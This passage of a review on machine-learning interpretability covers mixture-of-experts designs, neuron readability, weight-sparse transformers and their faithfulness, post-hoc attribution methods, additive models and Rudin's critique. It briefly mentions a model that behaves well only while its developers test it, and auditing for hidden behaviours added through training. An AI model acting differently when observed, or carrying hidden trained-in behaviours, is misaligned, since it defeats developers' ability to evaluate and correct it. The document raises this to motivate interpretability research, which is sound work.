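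### Splitting a layer into many small experts

Many large language models replace the feed-forward network with a mixture of experts, which consists of several smaller networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Ordinary experts are too broad to label individually. MONET, which Park and colleagues introduced in late 2024, has 262,144 experts in each layer, so each can be far more specialised.

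Storing that many separate networks would be impractical, so MONET builds its experts from shared parts. Pairing each of 512 parts in one list with each of 512 parts in another gives 262,144 experts, so the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Park and colleagues trained models of up to 4.1 billion parameters and found experts that responded to narrow topics. When they switched off the experts associated with one subject, the model lost much more of its ability in that subject than in others. They also switched off experts associated with programming languages and with toxic text.

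These interventions show that knowledge is divided among groups of experts in ways people can recognise. They are weaker evidence about any single expert, because the researchers removed experts in large groups. Two experts that share a part are also not fully separate, because changing that part affects both.

MoE-X, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the number of experts small and is designed to make the neurons inside them readable. It treats the experts as one very wide layer in which most neurons are inactive. The experts use ReLU, which produces exact zeros, and the router favours experts that will have few active neurons for the token. In tests on chess and ordinary text, MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2, and its neurons scored higher on interpretability than the features of sparse autoencoders. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the comparison doesn't show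 how the design would perform at current sizes. Some of the interpretability scores were also generated automatically, and Heap and colleagues later found that such scores were high even for networks with random weights.

Routers can make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens the router sends to that expert, so it may seem to specialise in legal terms, for example, because its expert gets few other words. To check this in two ordinary mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent specialisation in those two models came from the sorting. The same check would be worth running on MONET and MoE-X.

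### Ordinary neurons, examined again

All these designs assume that ordinary neurons are hard to read, and the evidence for this once seemed strong. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, and that an OpenAI project Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

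Cammarata's October 2026 essay, presented as a working hypothesis, begins with InceptionV1, the image classifier that contained the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Elhage and colleagues could not rule out that cat faces and car fronts had something in common, but they thought it simpler to assume that the network had grouped unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the debate.

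Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements that engineers had adopted to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, though smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars where larger versions had several for particular types. Superposition would predict that a network short of neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things, so this result counts against it, at least for this network. The retraining also supports the general idea behind SoLU, since architectural changes made the neurons readable, even though nobody had designed them for that purpose.

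Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise when a neuron first learns one thing and then extends to neighbouring ones during training, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

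Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent overstates the change, because the models, the tools and the standard of what counts as interpretable all changed at once. Cammarata's estimate also depends on how far into the weak activations a reader looks, the same issue that undermined the blinded test of SoLU. Cammarata replies that weak activations mostly add related things. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

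### Testing what neurons contribute

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a further reason to worry less about weak activations. The normalisation after SoLU can enlarge weak activations, but those in an ordinary layer don't pass through such a step, so ignoring them carries less risk of missing something important.

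Tigges and colleagues also tested descriptions of neurons that AI agents had written based on experiments. Using only a description, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage. This task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons do at high activations but miss a substantial part. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

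Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so the same output can be useful for several unrelated inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" in two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name, but the neuron has one clear role when judged by its output.

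Researchers tested such interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which had been in doubt. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that each have a recognizable meaning.

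Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the neurons on practical tasks in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Without labelled examples, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours added to a model by further training. The steering and auditing results are good evidence that the neurons' labels describe real effects, because a wrong label would have led to the wrong change.

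### Objections and missing concepts

The essay also met sharp criticism. According to the same news report, which draws on *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. His figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90 percent, since Hilton's concerns whole computations and Cammarata's concerns the labels of single neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of them to.

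Older networks also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, a network from 2012, with principal components, directions that each combine many neurons. It finds that the neurons account for the network's behaviour less completely and are harder for people to understand. Cammarata could attribute this to the faults of early architectures, but that explanation would need a test like the retraining of InceptionV1.

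Even readable neurons may not cover every concept a model uses. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that the strongest neuron activations were about as interpretable as transcoder features, and that many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. The other transcoder features represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron stood for, but they varied between training runs and did not match how the layer responds to small changes in its input. It is unclear whether the model uses those concepts or whether they are only a convenient way to describe its activity.

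In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that superposition occurs in the residual stream and not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that compressing information is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, a person could label every neuron and still be unable to read the vectors that carry information between layers.

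The number of neurons is a separate obstacle. The per-token count that inneratom-ai found to grow with model size reaches about 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues warned that labelling every neuron in a large model would not make its overall behaviour understandable, because people would still need a way to organise or summarise millions of labels.

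## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

A reader can know what a neuron stands for without knowing how the network computes it. In an ordinary transformer, each feed-forward neuron reads from every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the vector at each position), so it can have thousands of incoming weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. (This OpenAI team is not the Gao and colleagues who surveyed intrinsic interpretability.) Sparse weights limit which neurons and channels can affect each other directly in any text, whereas sparse attention limits which positions exchange information in a given text.

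### Keeping only the largest weights

If a model spreads the concept "inside a string" over 50 channels, a neuron that uses the concept needs a nonzero weight for each of them, but it has only a few. This pushes training toward giving the concept its own channel. A neuron with few inputs also has less room to mix unrelated concepts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, calls this its "central research bet".

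Sparse activations, as in a sparse autoencoder, make each feature active only occasionally, but an active feature can still influence thousands of others. According to a short forum post from the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee sparse connections.

Training starts with a dense model. After each update, the researchers keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.05 and could keep two weights, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. The next update still applies to all four, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if the update makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight. The share of weights kept shrinks steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target.

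The limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, so the researchers could widen a model without adding more nonzero weights. Most of their models had eight layers and 2,048 channels, and were trained on Python code that other language models had written. At various points in each layer, the models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations. One part, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it, stayed dense. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

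Removing weights from a network after training may not work as well. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) did this to a vision transformer and found that its weights became more modular but its computation did not.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a Python snippet. In one, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string, and the only clue is the line that first assigned the variable a value.

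They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They treated the model as a network of nodes, where a node is a neuron, a single number in a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node gets a switch. A node that is on works as usual, while a node that is off always outputs its average over the training text. The switches have the same settings for every prompt and every position. An optimiser adjusts them to minimise

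task loss + c × number of nodes left on,

where c is a constant. A switch can't move gradually from off to on, so the optimiser calculates its adjustments as if the switch followed a smooth curve.

The target was a task loss of 0.15, which means the model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit's nodes, the rest of the model did very badly on the task.

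Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both.

### Closing a quotation mark

A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so the team chose three that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

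Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a mark is present. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it encodes the type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query at the end of the string is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type. A positive output makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative output makes a single one more likely.

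The researchers also checked parts of this account on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant everywhere raised the model's average loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 for removing it, so treating it as constant is a good approximation but not an exact one. Only some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges, and this circuit uses only 9 of them, so even here a full account of the components would have to explain what the other 32 do.

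### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

Another task is to end a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is a list within a list. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head with nearly equal weights averages this signal over all the text so far to estimate nesting depth. A second head uses the estimate as its query and raises the score for two closing brackets if the estimate is high. If it is low, an attention sink takes nearly all the weight, so the head adds almost nothing.

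Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the second head switches on when the average is above 0.15.

| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | One |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Two |
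| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and both occurred. The complete model closed long nested lists with one bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may also average. The successful predictions are the paper's best evidence that a circuit describes the model's real computation, because they were about inputs that had not been used to find the circuit.

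The description is still a simplification. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

The third circuit distinguishes sets from strings in two steps. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gave the variable its value, such as "set()". When the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that token and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues consider this only a partial explanation. In the more complex circuits, concepts often remain spread over several nodes that also do other jobs.

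### Why sparse models are expensive

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, mostly because of hardware. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, the chip must either multiply a great many zeros or use its slower units. Training also calculates updates for all the weights, including those that are zero, and many neurons end up never activating.

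Better software could narrow the efficiency gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that these sparse models can never match dense ones, because moving each weight separately takes extra circuitry. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) and look for patterns that also occur in larger models, but they don't expect to train a leading model this way. The forum post on kinds of sparsity describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits.

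The team also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem. Longer training didn't help, because it generally made the models' circuits larger, even though it improved their predictions.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

If people keep using dense models, a sparse model is more useful when it can be used to explain one of them. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge connecting the two before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back.

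Training rewards both accurate translation and hybrids that predict the same next token as the dense model. A hybrid might run the first three layers of the dense model, pass the activations through a bridge and finish with the sparse model, or it might start with the sparse model and finish with the dense one. Training uses only hybrids with a single switch between models, since the number of possible combinations doubles with every layer.

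To test the bridges, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. They gave the model a string that opened with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was smaller in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

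Both results suggest that the dense model represents something close to what the sparse channel represents, but they don't show that the two models compute it in the same way. The researchers chose both channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

### A replication that questioned the pruning

In early 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, on the forum LessWrong. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories and looked for circuits with nearly the same method. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

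Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful. One task was to complete sentences such as "when mia was at the park, she". In a nonsense version, the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. No model would have learned this rule from stories, so there should be no circuit for it. But by switching nodes off, the optimiser found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed fewer nodes, about 10, but 30 is still very few.

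A comment on the post suggests how this can happen. Suppose that after a man's name, one node adds 5 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 5. In the full model they cancel out. If the optimiser switches off only the second, the model predicts "is". With thousands of nodes to choose from, the optimiser can find many such combinations.

Some nodes also worked differently in the circuit than in the full model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", one node in the circuit tracked the gender of the first name and adjusted the score for "him" accordingly. In the full model, the node's activation at the final word didn't depend on the first name. In a circuit for the simpler pronoun task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, but in the full model it focused on the name.

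The circuits could also generalise differently from the full model. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. In these sentences, a model can choose the right pronoun either by using the first person's pronoun or by using the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders matched, which means they had used the second rule.

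Normalisation may cause part of the problem. Switching off most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up what is left. A few nodes with weak effects can therefore appear sufficient. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger. The larger circuits generalised better in one model but worse in another.

### What the criticism means for the original results

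Drori blames the pruning method and says the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori's method also differed from the original team's in an important way, setting switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter who appears to belong to the original team was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, writing that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The commenter found the evidence that nodes change roles very clear and welcomed more rigorous tests.

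In the original paper, Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires a circuit to keep working when each supposedly irrelevant node is given values it takes on other texts, instead of one fixed average. It also requires nodes' values to be interchangeable whenever the explanation treats them as equivalent. They found the first requirement much harder to meet than their own test, and their circuits met the second only for some tasks.

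Drori's criticism applies less to the bracket circuit, because studying that circuit led to correct predictions of errors in the complete model. The sixteenfold difference in size is less certain, because it depends on the pruning method used for every circuit. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

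The comment about cancelling nodes suggests one such change. After the optimiser has chosen which nodes to keep, an adversary chooses which of the others to switch off to maximise the loss. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of deletions would fail. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in each text and break faithful circuits too.

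### Can a single weight be described?

A circuit explains what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one short description could cover all the text where a weight matters. They set a weight to zero, found the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for those positions as short Python functions. One weight mattered mainly at the words "import" and "from".

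To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, the rule recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0008, those positions recover 20 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions.

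The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed in samples from the feed-forward layers. The last column counts only weights whose average score was reliably high over ten further portions of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
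| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.) Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The four models also ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points. This is good evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to describe. But by the strictest measure, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no adequate description.

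Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of weights in the sparse models have an explanation if you count the zeros as explained. This is true mostly because about 98 or 99 percent of the weights are zero, and knowing that a connection is absent doesn't explain what the remaining ones do.

Describing weights can still reveal more than describing neurons. One neuron in OpenAI's model seemed simply to detect numbers, but different weights among its nine nonzero incoming ones mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, some weights of a neuron for verbs of speech raised its activation at "said" and "whispered", while others lowered it at "thought" and "believed".

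The rules could use only a few neighbouring tokens, so they would miss a weight that depends on a sentence's meaning. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, a rule based on a single token scored −0.98, while a rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. So the true share of describable weights may be higher. Even a perfect rule would specify only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

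### Larger models

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applied the same training method to models with about 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At the highest sparsity, 90 percent of the weights are zero and roughly 42 million remain. That is a large number for a sparse model, but each neuron keeps about a tenth of its connections, compared with a thousandth in OpenAI's sparsest models. The paper studies how conclusions about circuits depend on the method used to find them, so it doesn't show that a model of this size is readable as a whole.

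## Comparison with explaining a finished model and with fully interpretable models

Building an interpretable component into a network usually means retraining the network. The alternatives are a post-hoc explanation, which leaves the network unchanged, and a fully interpretable model, which replaces it.

### LIME and SHAP

To explain one prediction about a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out random patches in many copies and records the class score for each copy. It then fits a linear model with one weight per patch, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. A weight of 0.3 means that showing the patch raised the score by about 0.3. If the network's responses are far from linear, the weights describe them poorly.

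SHAP divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It starts with no features known, adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Suppose a loan model's score is 0 with neither income nor debt known, 4 with income alone, 0 with debt alone and 10 with both. Income adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7. Debt adds 0 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.

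| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 | 6 |
| Debt first | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |

The contributions add up to 10, but a reader who sees only the 7 and the 3 cannot tell that debt matters only in combination with income. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, makes a similar complaint about plots of SHAP values for *Titanic* passengers. Passengers with the same feature value get quite different contributions, and the plots don't show which other features are responsible.

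With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so software usually approximates the average. It also has to fill in each unknown feature, often with a value from another person. This can create an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for such an applicant may reveal little about its output for real ones.

### Gradient methods

For an image, a saliency map shows the absolute value of the class score's gradient at each pixel. The gradient is exact only for tiny changes in the input. Suppose an output rises with an input x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the whole output depends on x.

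Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplying by the distance. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x contributes 1. The contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. A different baseline can give different contributions. Another variant, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit, which makes the maps look cleaner.

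### Maps that survive randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation did not, however many layers they randomised. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training.

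With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shapes in the picture reappear in the map whatever the network has learned. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had only memorised arbitrary answers.

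*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found faults in the randomisation test. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of the image and checked whether the prediction changed as the map implied. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients on this check.

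*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. A map that never changes should fail, but the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied such a check to a built-in design that gives each image patch its own contribution, and the maps changed a great deal. This is reassuring, but maps of random noise would also have passed the check.

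*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 post-hoc methods on eight image models and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative scored best at locating objects on most models, but a stricter test using the objects' exact outlines showed that the usual measure was too lenient. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes its own method, reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. People who use these methods therefore need to test them on their own model.

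### Additive models and an exact sum

For a yes-or-no prediction, an additive model's sum is usually the log-odds, which the function σ turns into a probability. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each feature's curve from many small decision trees, while a neural additive model uses a small neural network for each feature. That network may be complicated inside, but it has only one input, so a plot of its output against that input shows everything it does.

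Suppose such a model predicts whether a borrower will default.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −1.5 |
| Annual income | $20,000 | +0.6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +1.1 |
| Years in current job | 8 | −0.4 |

The sum is −0.2, which gives a probability of 45 percent. If the curve for missed payments is at −0.5 for someone with none, the same applicant without missed payments would get −1.8, or 14 percent, because the other contributions stay the same. SHAP values and the contributions in a B-cos network also add up exactly, but they can all shift when one input changes, so they don't support this kind of prediction.

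A purely additive model cannot represent an effect of income that depends on debt. Designers can add terms for pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and display each as a coloured map. In Koike's tests, pair terms cut an EBM's error on bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4 but made almost no difference on a diabetes dataset.

Koike also points out that an EBM can have such jagged curves and so many charts that experts cannot check them against what they know. BAM restricts every term to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. With 15 terms, its error on bicycle rentals was 66.0. A reader can follow all of an ordinary EBM's arithmetic but may still find a simpler, less accurate model easier to judge.

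### Accuracy on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe those results as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets themselves. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently ahead at classification.

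Newer black-box models have changed this comparison. TabArena, a public benchmark, rates methods by how often they beat one another, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91 percent (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The table shows ratings from late 2026, as reported in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the average percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset was lower than the listed method's.

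| Method | Rating, all 51 datasets | Rating, 13 regression datasets | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,359 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28.0% |

XGBoost combines many decision trees and was long a standard choice for tabular data. Its lead over the EBM implies a win rate of about 65 percent overall and 84 percent on the regression datasets, though its lead in average error is small. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model pretrained on many tables, and it predicts from labelled rows of a new table without further training. Its expected win rate against the EBM is about 98 percent.

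This gap is recent. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, the leading method was only 123 points above XGBoost, compared with about 600 now. An additive model still performs almost as well as boosted trees on many tables, but it may be considerably further behind the best available model.

### Why additive models don't work on pixels and words

Additive models need inputs that mean something individually. "Missed payments" has the same meaning for every applicant, but the pixel in row 80, column 120 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. No curve for that pixel's brightness could detect dogs. Adding terms for pairs of pixels doesn't solve the problem, because a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 1.3 billion pairs, and recognising an ear takes many pixels at once. Words mean more individually than pixels do, but "not", "good" and "hardly" still depend on the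 words around them.

BagNets and Backpack models still use a sum, but each needs an opaque network to compute the terms. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks instead put a learned curve on every connection and stack several layers of these connections. A person can plot each curve, but according to Gao and colleagues' survey, these networks are slow, hard to train and less accurate than ordinary ones as they grow.

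### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would itself be an interpretable model and could replace the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody may know which people those are.

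An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could produce the same pattern.

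On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If 1 percent of entries are wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

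Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, and suggests forbidding black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations to publish how well interpretable alternatives perform. This would be useful even to people who reject the rest of the argument, because it would show how much the black box improves performance.

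### Where the argument is weaker

Most of Rudin's examples involve tables with meaningful columns. For images, the essay claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, accepts that the definition of interpretability changes for raw data. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees that complex models are not always more accurate, but finds that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability appears in some situations. Language fits well with how a later survey, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), describes these situations, as cases where the function to learn is complex and there is enough data to learn it.

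Another objection is that interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise to build. Rudin concedes this, but considers a flawed decision about someone's freedom or health worse. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very simple models took significantly longer to train. The extra computing may take hours for a small table of data, but language models with sparse weights need far more.

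A replacement also cannot explain the model people already use. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone can miss serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only while its developers test it. This is a reason to study the insides of existing models, even with imperfect methods. Rudin's point about faithfulness applies mainly to explanations that imitate a model, and ablation does not imitate the model. Gao and colleagues accept that such experiments are more faithful, but note that many small findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

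### What people do with explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared Grad-CAM with three built-in designs: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Most of the studies used photographs of birds without naming the species, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the answer they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The table gives the results for birds.

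| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the right answer, model correct | Picked the right answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

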